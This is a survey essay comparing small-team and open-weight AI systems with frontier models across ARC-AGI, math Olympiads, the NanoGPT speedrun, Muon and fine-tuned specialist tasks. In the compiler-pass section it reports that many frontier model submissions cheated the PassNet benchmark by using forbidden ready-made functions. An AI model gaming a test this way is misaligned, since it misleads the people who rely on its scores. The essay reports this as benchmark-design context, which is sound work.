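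Jolicoeur-Martineau measured these scores on puzzles that anyone can download. When ARC Prize, which runs the contest, tested TRM on its semi-private puzzles, the scores were slightly lower, at 40 and 6.2 per cent, and the runs cost around $2 a puzzle.

Liao and Gu's CompressARC, which won third prize for papers, has only 76,000 parameters and trains from random weights on a single puzzle, with no other data. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card and solves 20 per cent of the first set. It doesn't compete with frontier models, but it suggests that little of this task depends on training on internet text.

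### Scaffolds around closed models

Outside the contest, a team may use any model and spend any amount. Poetiq, a start-up, built a scaffold in which Gemini 3 Pro proposes a solution, gets feedback on it and tries again. ARC Prize checked the result, and Chollet and colleagues report that the score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31 to 54 per cent while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

Johan Land's system scored higher in February 2026, reaching 72.9 per cent at about $39 a puzzle. His software sends each puzzle to existing closed models, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-5.2, asks for solutions by several different methods, and has models compare the candidates. Land trained no model himself. The strongest version of GPT-5.2 had scored 54 per cent on its own. This is good evidence that one developer can get more out of frontier models than their makers' own interfaces do, but it doesn't show that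 anyone can do without those models, since the system stops working if their makers withdraw access.

The lead was also short, ending later that month when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer, scored 84.6 per cent at about $14 a puzzle.

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 16.0% | – | Semi-private |
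| NVARC | November 2025 | 24.0% | $0.20 | Private |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 | Semi-private |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's scaffold | Late 2025 | 54% | $31 | Semi-private |
| Johan Land's system | February 2026 | 72.9% | $39 | Semi-private |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 84.6% | $14 | Semi-private |

When the contest closed on 3 November 2025, NVARC was ahead of any frontier model used without a scaffold, though a scaffold around Grok 4 had already reached 29.4 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro passed NVARC within weeks. With 120 puzzles, each of these scores has a standard error of about 4 points, which leaves the gap between 24 and 31 per cent uncertain but not the gap between 24 and 84.6 per cent.

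Chollet and colleagues acknowledge some risk that the semi-private puzzles have leaked through the makers' interfaces, which may slightly inflate the closed models' scores. They also think frontier models now do well partly because their training covers this kind of puzzle. But NVARC's artificial puzzles gave its model similar training, and no plausible amount of leakage would explain a 60-point difference.

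### The 2026 contest

The 2026 contest has separate tracks for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose rules the player must discover. The ARC-AGI-2 track offers a bonus for the first eligible entry to solve 85 per cent of the private puzzles. Entries were due on 2 November, and ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a first-track entry that used AlexNot, a program with no neural network. AlexNot looks for the shortest program that explains a puzzle's examples, starting from hand-written hints about shapes, counting and movement. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 each. It finished the contest's 240 puzzles in under five minutes, leaving nearly all the permitted time for NVARC's published system. The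 two systems together scored 31.53 per cent on the leaderboard.

The two developers reported that figure themselves, and it comes from the leaderboard puzzles, so it may not hold on the private ones. If it does, contest entries improved by 7 or 8 points in a year. The best frontier model score rose by nearly 70 points between July 2025 and February 2026. The hardware limit was the contestants' main constraint, since no one can run a frontier-sized model on four L4 chips. They are still well ahead on efficiency. Nobody has shown a frontier model solving a quarter of these puzzles at 20 cents a puzzle, as NVARC's published weights do, but Gemini 3 Pro was already close, solving 31 per cent at 81 cents a puzzle.

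ARC Prize gave its first interim prizes for ARC-AGI-3 in the summer. All three winning entries ran open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters on the contest's own machines. The first, from the research company Tufa Labs, had Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B write and run Python code as it played. The other two showed pictures of the game to Google's Gemma-4-31B and asked it for the next moves. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools worsened the model's results and that the gains came from better starting models and from letting the model see images. The third-placed entrant built a system to generate and compare several moves, but his best run did not use it. He also warned that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the hidden ones, which is a strong practical reason to use hidden tests.

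ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the frontier model scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games on 3 September 2026, at a total cost of $26,000.

### New mathematics problems

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, applies the same idea to mathematics. Mathematicians write new problems for each round, so they can't be in anyone's training data. Entries run offline, and each answer is a whole number that a computer can check.

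The second round ended in April 2025. Entries had four L4 chips and five hours for 50 hidden problems, an average of six minutes each. A team from Nvidia won by solving 34 of them. Its members included Ivan Sorokin, who was later one of the two members of NVARC. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. The team collected 540,000 problems from online forums and had open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, write 3.2 million solutions. It fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions of this kind, then taught it to write and run Python where a calculation would help. In the contest, the model made several attempts at each problem, and the software took the most common answer. The software stopped early when enough attempts agreed, to save time for harder problems.

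This method is again distillation, followed by a vote, and the results on the hidden problems show that it works on mathematics the model cannot have seen. The score of 34 out of 50 is only a rough measure, with a standard error of about 3 problems. OpenAI ran a preview of its o3 model on the 50 leaderboard problems from the same round, without the hardware limit, and solved more than 40, so the result does not show equality with the frontier.

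For the third round, which ran from November 2025 to April 2026, the organisers provided H100 chips and set harder problems, with answers of up to five digits. An H100 has enough memory to run OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and many entrants simply ran that model with Python and took a vote among its answers. Using this better free model replaced much of the training that had won the second round.

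### Kimi K3 on the 2026 Olympiads

Unlike the contests above, which keep models small, an experiment from October 2026 puts an elaborate scaffold around one of the largest open-weight models. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* that Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 got full marks on the 2026 international Olympiads in mathematics (IMO), physics (IPhO) and informatics (IOI), and 97.1 out of 100 in chemistry (IChO). The researchers are from Nvidia, Amazon, and universities in China and the United States.

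Their scaffold divides the work between two agents and two tools:

1. A worker agent receives the problem and the conditions for accepting a solution, and writes a first version.
2. If it lacks a fact or a method, it sends a specific question to a wiki. The chemistry wiki draws on textbooks and older Olympiad problems, and the mathematics wiki stores theorems that earlier runs have proved.
3. A reviewer agent reads the solution and the original problem but not the worker's reasoning, so that the worker's mistakes don't mislead it. It can't edit the solution, only list faults.
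4. A verifier program checks whatever a machine can check. For mathematics, this is a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can confirm every step. For programming, the agents write test cases and run the code.
5. If the reviewer or the verifier objects, the worker revises the solution and the loop starts again. It ends when both accept or the budget runs out.

QED-Nano's scaffold also revises proofs, but it relies only on the model's own judgement. Here, at least in mathematics, a wrong proof can't be accepted.

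The baseline in the next table is the same model running in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding agents, with an instruction to keep working towards a goal.

| Model | IOI (of 600) | IMO (of 6) | IPhO (of 30) | IChO (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 562 | 6 | 30 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with loop | 600 | 6 | 30 | 97.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 400 | 4 | 30 | 65.0 |
| Kimi K3 with loop | 600 | 6 | 30 | 97.1 |
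| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 347 | 4 | 28.4 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with loop | 411 | 4 | 28.8 | 60.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 249 | 2 | 28.3 | 54.8 |
| GLM-5.3 with loop | 428 | 4 | 29.9 | 58.8 |

Kimi K3 with the loop beats GPT-5.6 Sol without it on two of the four Olympiads and ties on the other two. When both models use the loop, they are practically equal, but scores on three of the four tests have reached the maximum, so those tests can no longer distinguish the models. The physics Olympiad can't show whether the loop helps Kimi, which already had full marks without it.

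Zhang and colleagues conclude that systematic feedback can make up for large differences between models. Their table supports this for Kimi K3 but hardly at all for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which started 6 points behind Kimi in chemistry and finished 36 behind. If the wiki simply supplied missing facts, both models should have gained. It seems a model must already be good at using criticism and references before the loop can help it much.

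#### Who marked the answers

The Olympiads' own juries did none of the grading, and the method differed by subject. In mathematics, a Lean checker called Comparator decided whether each proof was correct, and a proof that failed got no marks. In informatics, the programming contest website Codeforces ran the solutions against hidden tests. Both methods are about as reliable as grading gets. In physics and chemistry, a language model marked the answers using the official marking schemes and people checked its marks, so Kimi's 32-point gain in chemistry was measured less reliably than its gains in mathematics and informatics.

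Lean has a drawback too. A Lean proof establishes only a formal statement, which a person or program must first translate from the original problem. Another company, Axiom Math, had translated the six IMO problems. When a problem asks for a value, the formal version sometimes includes it, which leaves the solver less to do than a contestant. Kimi's six out of six therefore isn't directly comparable with the 30 of 42 points that official graders gave Nvidia's system for proofs in ordinary prose.

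Zhang and colleagues write that there is no leakage because the competitions are so recent, but they also acknowledge as a limitation that they cannot rule out contamination. By October, solutions to all these problems were online. If Kimi's runs could use the mathematics wiki to look up lemmas that GPT-5.6 had proved, some of Kimi's success is due to that closed model.

#### How much of the gain is extra computation?

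There was no common budget, and the loop uses more computation than a single agent. Zhang and colleagues partly answer this objection with an experiment on 100 research-level problems in Lean, in which GPT-5.6 could work for up to 150 hours either with the loop or in plain Codex. With the loop, it kept making progress and solved 63 problems. In plain Codex, it solved 34 and stopped making progress after about 30 hours, so more time alone would not have produced the gain.

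A second experiment compares three levels of support on 50 university-level problems, again in Lean. These results are provisional.

| Model | One request | Codex | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 46 | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 4 | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 4 | 13 |

In Codex, the gap between GPT-5.6 and Kimi was 42 problems, and the loop cut it to 3. OpenAI built Codex for its own models, which may explain part of the original gap, since testing a closed model with its maker's tools can overstate its lead.

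Chollet and colleagues argue that current reasoning systems can reliably automate a task if their training covers the necessary knowledge and the task gives a checkable signal. The loop supplies some of that knowledge and feedback from outside the model, which is much easier when a checker already exists. Small teams still depend on others for costly training and hardware, since Moonshot trained Kimi K3 and few small teams own machines that can run it. The closed rival was also already a generation old, because GPT-6 Astra had appeared in September.

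### The NanoGPT speedrun

Unlike these tests, which all measure finished systems, the NanoGPT speedrun measures how fast people can pre-train a small model. The researcher Keller Jordan started it in 2024. Entrants use eight H100 chips to train a language model on a public collection of web text, and they try to bring its average loss on held-out text to 3.28 or lower in the least time. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached that loss when he reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Entrants publish their code and must repeat the run often enough to show that the result isn't luck.

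| Date | Minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's version |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate, newer way of encoding word positions |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimiser |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Changes to the network's layers |
| 6 November 2024 | 8.2 | Shortcuts that carry the input words to later layers |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 | Faster attention over long stretches of text |
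| January 2025 | 3.0 | Mixed long and short attention, among other changes |

By the end of 2025 the record was below two and a half minutes. Most of the improvement came from learning more from each token rather than processing tokens faster. Karpathy's run used 10 billion tokens and the three-minute run used about 0.73 billion, nearly 14 times fewer, while the time per token hardly changed.

A three-minute speedrun takes 0.4 chip-hours and costs less than a dollar, so anyone with access to the machine can test dozens of ideas in a day, which helps outsiders. However, the held-out text is public and never changes, and after so many records some of the tricks probably work only for this text and this model size. The speedrun also doesn't compare anyone with a frontier model. Its value is in the methods it produces, of which Muon has spread the furthest.

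### How Muon works

An optimiser turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual one, AdamW, treats every weight separately. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Muon: An optimizer for hidden layers in neural networks*, describe these steps:

1. Add the new gradient $G_t$ to a running total of earlier ones, $B_t = \mu B_{t-1} + G_t$, where $\mu$ is a little below 1.
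2. Scale the total, $X = B_t / \lVert B_t \rVert$, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
3. Five times over, replace $X$ by

$$aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

with $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$.

4. Change the weights by $W \leftarrow W - \eta X$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The third step is new. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. In a typical gradient a few patterns are very strong and the rest are weak, so ordinary updates mostly follow the strong ones. The formula keeps the patterns but changes each strength $s$ to $as + bs^3 + cs^5$. When it is applied five times, a strength of 0.9 becomes 0.82, 0.95, 0.75, 1.05 and then 0.68, while a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and then 0.71. One pattern started nine times as strong as the other, and they end up about equal,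 so the network also learns from patterns that ordinary updates would neglect.

Computing the patterns exactly would be slow, but these five repetitions need only matrix multiplication, which is what the chips do best. They add less than 1 per cent to the speedrun model's computation. Muon also stores only one running total per weight, while AdamW stores two averages. It trains only the matrices inside the network, so AdamW still trains the rest, such as the word embeddings.

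### From a speedrun to Kimi K2

Muon came from work on a 124-million-parameter model, and nobody knew at first whether it would work at scale. Moonshot tested it in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). Moonshot added weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing without limit, and adjusted the size of the updates to the shape of each matrix. With these changes, Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52 per cent of the computation. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, with a further variant that prevents the attention layers from becoming unstable. Zhipu used Muon for GLM-4.5.

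Researchers dispute the size of the benefit. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned each optimiser with equal care and found that methods like Muon were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. They suspect that many reported gains come from comparing a well-tuned new method with a badly tuned old one. Moonshot's successful runs show that Muon works for very large models, but not that it halves the compute needed for training.

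Jordan published Muon, companies worth tens of billions of dollars adopted it within a year, and OpenAI hired him. Muon does not meet Ho's condition of helping the poorer side more, because most small teams never pre-train a model. They benefit from it mainly when Moonshot or Zhipu releases the weights of models trained with it.

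## Specialist models compared with frontier models on working tasks

Many organisations need to label reports, extract facts from text or make programs run faster. In 2026, four research teams fine-tuned open-weight models for tasks like these and compared them with frontier models.

| Task | Starting model | Training data | Frontier models | Test | Specialist's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
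| Dating bleeding in head-scan reports | Gemma-3-12B | 2,000 reports labelled by GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 100 reports | Level |
| Naming the relation between two people, places or things | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Up to 200,000 labelled examples | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53,123 examples | Ahead |
| Writing compiler passes | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3,899 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 200 tasks | Behind |
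| Predicting what readers highlight | Qwen3-8B | 10,000 documents ranked by five frontier models | The same five | 217 documents | Level with the best |

The one clear win came in the study that gave the frontier models the least help.

### Labels from radiology reports

Radiologists write their findings as free text, so a hospital that wants to find every patient with a certain kind of bleeding has to turn that text into labels. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this for bleeding inside the skull. Their model reads a head-scan report and answers yes or no for each of four labels: acute, subacute, chronic, and acute-on-chronic (fresh bleeding on top of old). A report can have several labels or none.

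The Emory University team started from Google's Gemma-3-12B and compared two kinds of training data. GPT-4o labelled 2,000 real reports for the first set and wrote 2,000 new ones for the second, modelling each on three real reports that shared a label. The team also trained Gemma in two ways, either to write out the four answers or, with a small added layer, to give a probability for each label.

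Three radiologists labelled the 100 test reports and settled their disagreements. The score for each label is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the reports that correctly received the label, $FP$ those that wrongly received it, and $FN$ those that should have received it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average over the four labels.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Reports with all labels right |
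|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untuned | 0.667 | 66 |
| Real reports, written answers | 0.845 | 85 |
| Real reports, added layer | 0.792 | 75 |
| Synthetic reports, written answers | 0.645 | 58 |
| Synthetic reports, added layer | 0.635 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.850 | 86 |

The best specialist got one fewer report right than GPT-4o. Switching from synthetic to real reports raised the score by 16 to 20 points, while the choice of training method changed it by at most 5.

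Macro-F1 weights every label equally, however rare, and only five test reports were subacute and six chronic. About three-quarters of the best specialist's gain over untuned Gemma came from the subacute label. The scores imply that untuned Gemma gave this label to 12 reports and was right on four of them, while the specialist made no mistakes with it. GPT-4o found all six chronic cases but wrongly gave that label to 13 other reports. The specialist did about as badly on chronic bleeding because it had learned from GPT-4o's labels. The models often confused old bleeding with old strokes or the effects of surgery.

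### Why the synthetic reports failed

GPT-4o labelled the real reports in the same way that it later labelled the test reports, so the student only had to learn how GPT-4o labels text that radiologists write. For the synthetic set, GPT-4o started with a label and wrote a report to fit it. Such a report is probably a clear case, without the mentions of old strokes and past operations that make real reports hard to label.

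Mansuri and colleagues hypothesize that generated text leaves out unusual cases, but they did not test this explanation. Their results give it limited support, because the models trained on synthetic reports did worse than untuned Gemma on the common labels rather than the rare ones.

Among the versions with the added layer, the one trained on synthetic reports found bleeding in 8 of the 19 test reports that had none, compared with 4 for the one trained on real reports. Neither training set contained any reports without bleeding, so that omission can't explain the difference. The synthetic version was also overconfident. When the team used separate reports to choose better cut-offs for its probabilities, the number of fully correct test reports rose from 54 to 66, the same as for untuned Gemma. Part of the problem was therefore a bias towards answering yes, which is fairly easy to correct.

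The failure was also less complete than the team's summary suggests. They write that the models trained on synthetic data did not beat untuned Gemma at any training size, yet one scored 0.735 after training on 1,000 reports. They tried only one recipe for synthetic data. Synthetic data can work, as Gudibande and colleagues' ChatGPT-written questions did, but a team with real examples of its task should start with those.

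### Six dollars to train, and what it saves

Labelling the reports cost $4.88 and the final training run cost $1.17. Mansuri and colleagues estimate that the specialist model then costs $0.00016 per report, compared with $0.0024 for GPT-4o, and breaks even at about 900 reports a year.

Despite these figures, saving money is a poor reason to train this model unless a hospital already has the hardware. Labelling 100,000 reports a year with GPT-4o would cost only $240. The specialist model's lower price assumes that an $8,000 graphics card runs for 4,000 hours a year, long enough to label 18 million reports. The estimate also leaves out staff time.

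Privacy is a better reason, since patient reports can stay inside the hospital once the model is trained. The hospital also controls which version it uses. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model, and the hospital would then have to check the accuracy of the new version or a replacement.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and in this study it answered without examples or step-by-step reasoning. A current frontier model would have little room to do better except on chronic bleeding, which accounts for 0.13 of the 0.15 points between GPT-4o's score and a perfect one. With instructions on telling old bleeding from old strokes, a newer model might well beat both GPT-4o and the specialist trained on its labels. Mansuri and colleagues think some of the reports are ambiguous, though, which no model can fix. The hospital could also relabel its 2,000 reports with the newer model and retrain the specialist.

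### Relation extraction and the untrained frontier model

The way researchers prompt the frontier model matters even more in relation extraction, where a model reads a sentence with two marked names and picks the relation between them from a list. If the sentence says that Headley graduated from Northrop High School, the right answer is "educatedAt". In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) fine-tuned five small models on one gaming graphics card and tested them on seven collections of news, web and encyclopaedia text.

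| Model | Parameters | Examples in the prompt | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, tuned | 0.5 billion | 2 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, tuned | 0.5 billion | 0 | 0.714 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 3 billion | 0 | 0.821 |
| RoBERTa, tuned | 0.125 billion | 0 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | 0 | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Undisclosed | 0 | 0.662 |

In the main comparison, between the first row and the last two, the half-billion-parameter model received two solved examples with every question and the frontier models received none. When the small model is trained and tested without examples, its lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 13.5 points to 2. The 3-billion-parameter model leads by 13 points even without examples, so a real advantage remains, though not for the smallest models.

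RoBERTa, a 2019 model that chooses among fixed labels and cannot write text, does as well as the tuned language models here. This suggests that the advantage comes from training on the task rather than from recent progress in small language models. Christou and Tsoumakas draw the same conclusion and say their results don't mean that small models are intrinsically stronger.

Much of what the specialists learn is how each collection uses its labels. In one collection, the types of the two names (such as person or organisation) determine the answer, so a lookup table gets a perfect score. GPT-5.4 scored 0.926 there because it was not given the rule.

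The specialists' lead is larger in fiction. Christou and Tsoumakas also tested passages from novels that GPT-4o had labelled, occasionally with labels that weren't on the official list. The best specialist scored 0.749 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.324. With only the 48 official labels counted, the scores were 0.757 and 0.440. The gap was much smaller on biographical sentences labelled by people, at 0.917 to 0.832. Nearly a quarter of those test sentences also appeared in the training data, but removing them left the gap about the same.

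The frontier models also ran with settings suited to quick, inexpensive answers. GPT-5.4 did no reasoning, answers were limited to 64 tokens, and an answer counted only if it matched a label exactly. In the two literary collections, 13 per cent of GPT-5.4's answers weren't on the list of labels, which software can prevent by restricting the output. Christou and Tsoumakas left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it rarely produced a valid label. That model reasons before it answers, so it may have run out of tokens.

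Nobody has measured how much definitions, examples and reasoning would improve GPT-5.4's results on these tests. They would probably close much of the gap, because many of the errors concern conventions that could be explained in a prompt. Closing it completely would be harder on collections whose labels follow no clear rule.

### Compiler passes, a longer job

Liu, Wu and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, took the task in *PassNet* (2026) from their own field, neural-network compilers. A compiler rewrites a network's long series of operations so that they run faster, for instance by merging seven operations into one. Each rewriting rule, called a pass, has one part that finds a pattern and another that replaces it. The standard compiler, TorchInductor, uses rules written by experts, and it slowed down 43 per cent of the 9,526 program fragments the team examined.

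In the team's benchmark, a model writes passes for 200 groups of fragments, tests them, and improves them for up to 50 rounds. Roughly speaking, a correct result scores its speed relative to the original code, a wrong one scores 0.1, and the total is the geometric mean:

$$S = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{N} s_i\Bigr)^{1/N}$$

If half the fragments run correctly at their old speed and the other half fail, $S$ is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32. The full score also averages over stricter and looser definitions of a correct result.

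To train the specialists, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 4,476 other tasks twice each. They kept 3,899 of the attempts and fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on them.

| System | Fragments correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.3% | 0.108 |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 28.5% | 0.240 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8% | 0.139 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, tuned | 48.8% | 0.371 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.6% | 0.410 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.6% | 0.410 |
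| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (teacher) | 61.9% | 0.448 |
| TorchInductor | 85.0% | 0.706 |
| Original code | 100% | 1.000 |

Liu and colleagues say that the larger specialist approaches frontier performance, but they compare it with the score of 0.410. The best frontier model, which was the teacher, scored 0.448. More importantly, no model can yet do the job reliably. Every model scored far below the original code, so an engineer would do better to leave the program alone than to accept all the passes from any one model. A few passes were excellent, and one ran three times as fast as TorchInductor's version.

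This comparison is fairer than the one in relation extraction because every model had the same tools and the same number of rounds. However, only the specialists had practised under the benchmark's rules, which forbid using ready-made functions to do the work. During the benchmark's development, 29 to 50 per cent of the frontier models' submissions involved some kind of cheating, and the finished version blocks the tricks the team found. Including a few successful passes in the prompt might have shown the frontier models what the rules allow. Newer frontier models would probably also score higher, since the test leaves so much room for improvement.

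Some specialists fail badly on longer inputs. *Summarization Fine-Tuned Model*, from the open-source security project Stratosphere Linux IPS, describes a model the project trained to summarise network incidents. On a 10-point scale, the model scored 1.3 points below GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, on simple incidents and 4.5 points below it on the most complex ones. The larger incidents didn't fit into the 4,096 tokens the specialist could read. The exact gaps are uncertain because the test covered only 47 incidents.

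### Learning from several teachers

The radiology and compiler specialists each had one frontier model as a teacher, and neither outperformed it. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) used five frontier models as teachers. They work for Glasp, whose users highlight sentences in web articles, and they wanted to predict which sentences readers would highlight.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe had five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank the sentences in 10,000 documents by how likely readers were to highlight them, then trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce the average ranking. The training used no real highlights. On 217 new documents, Qwen3-8B tied with the best of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scoring 0.007 higher with a 95 per cent interval from −0.007 to +0.020. The average of the five models' rankings scored slightly higher than Qwen3-8B.

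The pair fixed their hypotheses and method of analysis before the test, which guards against picking a favourable measure afterwards. But all the data come from their own company's platform, and they have not released the articles or the student's weights. The frontier models also worked without examples of what readers had highlighted. Examples might have helped, because there was plenty of room to improve. In an earlier test on other documents, the best single model closed only about half the gap between the accuracy of a simple rule (choose the sentences nearest the top) and that of one group of readers predicting another's highlights.

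### Claims from companies

Companies make bolder claims and usually give less detail. Nosible's *Matching GPT-5.1 at Financial Sentiment with Active Learning and Qwen3* presents a small model that judges whether financial news is good or bad. The company claims that the model matches GPT-5.1, with 87.3 per cent accuracy on real-world data. It has released the model, so others can test this claim.

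Snorkel AI's *How Tool Discipline Let a 4B Model Outsmart a 235B Giant* (2026) says that a tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat a 235-billion-parameter model at answering questions about financial data. Snorkel AI wrote the tests itself, and the larger model is open-weight, so the result doesn't show how the small model compares with closed frontier models. Snorkel AI's explanation is still useful: large general models reason well but use tools carelessly, for example by inventing the names of database columns. A model with a few billion parameters may be able to learn to avoid such mistakes.

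*Small but mighty* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article by the law firm CMS, describes two larger commercial projects. One, a legal model built on Moonshot's trillion-parameter open-weight model Kimi 2.6, reportedly matches a frontier model at an eleventh of the cost. CMS takes this to mean the training cost, but the figure seems more likely to refer to running costs, because adapting existing weights should cost far less than an eleventh of a frontier training run.

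The other is a hedge fund's model, trained on the working methods of the fund's investment staff. It reportedly makes almost 30 per cent fewer errors than frontier models at a fourteenth of the cost. That could mean about 7 errors in a hundred instead of 10, or 35 instead of 50, so how much the improvement matters depends on the frontier models' error rate. Neither claim comes with a test that outsiders can repeat.

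### Will a specialist stay ahead?

CMS also describes a dispute over how long such advantages last. Companies have built models for medicine, law or finance for years, and the next general model has often overtaken them. Mansuri and colleagues cite recent research in which general frontier models beat specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks. Qwen3.5 likewise overtook small teams' coding agents when it came out.

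The opposing view is that a single firm can keep an advantage that a whole profession would lose, because every frontier laboratory has access to medical textbooks and court rulings but not to a hedge fund's record of its own analysts' decisions. A model won't learn how a particular firm does things by becoming more capable in general. In support of this view, RoBERTa, a 2019 design trained on the right examples, beat GPT-5.4 on all nine relation-extraction collections, although GPT-5.4 was not given those examples.

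The two sides differ mainly on that last condition, because a firm can also show its private data to a frontier model. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. CMS considers this effective on a smaller scale but less able to change how a model handles a whole field. The better method probably depends on the kind of knowledge. If a firm can write down its rules, it can put them in the prompt of each new frontier model on the day of release, and a specialist model's advantage will be short-lived. If the knowledge exists only in thousands of past decisions, training seems the better way to use it. Even then, the firm may not need an open-weight model, because some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning.

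The data may stay useful longer than any model trained on it, because a firm can repeat the training when a better open-weight model appears. In the radiology study, training took under two hours. Collecting the data could be harder. As CMS points out, the hedge fund relied on the judgement of its own professionals, and employees may not want to pass on decades of experience to a system that could replace them.

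Some users don't need the best model available. A hospital that has tested its labelling model and found it accurate enough loses little when a better one comes out, and it may prefer a model that never changes.

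## What small teams depend on and what could cut it off

A hospital may be happy with its labelling model now, but if it wants a better one next year, it will need a better starting model and probably a better teacher model, and it can't make either itself.

### Where the parts come from

| Project | Starting model | Teacher | Grader | Problems or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QED-Nano | Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | DeepSeekMath-V2 | GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI), using Gemini 3 Pro's marking schemes | Public contest problems |
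| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba) | Gemini (Google) | – | Collected questions |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1's 1.5B student | – | Known answers | Competition problems |
| SERA-32B | Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.6 (Zhipu) | Comparison of two patches | 121 codebases |
| Head-scan labels | Gemma-3-12B (Google) | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | – | 2,000 hospital reports |
| Highlight prediction | Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | – | 10,000 web articles |

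Four of these six projects started from an Alibaba model. DeepScaleR did so indirectly, because it started from one of R1's small student models, which DeepSeek had built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. LIMO, TinyZero, DeepSWE, SWE-Lego and both VibeThinker models also started from Qwen models. These projects are not a random sample, but the pattern fits the finding that a tiny share of the models on Hugging Face accounts for nearly all downloads.

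Some of these parts would be much easier to take away than others. Contest problems and code are public, and checking a known answer needs no supplier. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Access to a closed model can end overnight, but a team keeps the examples it has already collected. So a cut-off would mostly leave small teams with what they already have, and the damage would depend on how quickly starting models would otherwise have improved. The LIMO examples helped an older Qwen model far less than they helped Qwen2.5, and a team stuck with the older model could hardly have made up the difference with better examples.

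### What the licences allow

Open weights come with a licence, and Lambert sorts the current ones by what they demand.

| Condition | Models | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond MIT or Apache 2.0 | DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM-5.2, GPT-OSS, Gemma 4 | Keep the licence notice |
| Revenue limit | Kimi K3, MiniMax M3, Meta's Muse Spark Open | Make a separate agreement above $20 million |
| Security review | GLM-5.3 | Pass a review above $10 billion |
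| Branding | Llama 4 | Display "Built with Llama" and put "Llama" in the names of derived models |
| Use policy | Llama, Muse, MiniMax M3, Gemma 1 to 3 | Avoid the uses that the developer forbids |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses let a team modify a model, sell the result and keep its changes secret. These terms cover Qwen, the model family that matters most to small teams.

The revenue limits would rarely affect a small team directly, since few earn close to $20 million, but they could affect its users. The limit in Kimi K3's licence applies to companies that sell access to the running model. A large hosting company would probably need Moonshot's agreement to offer a small team's specialist version of Kimi K3, so that version might reach fewer people.

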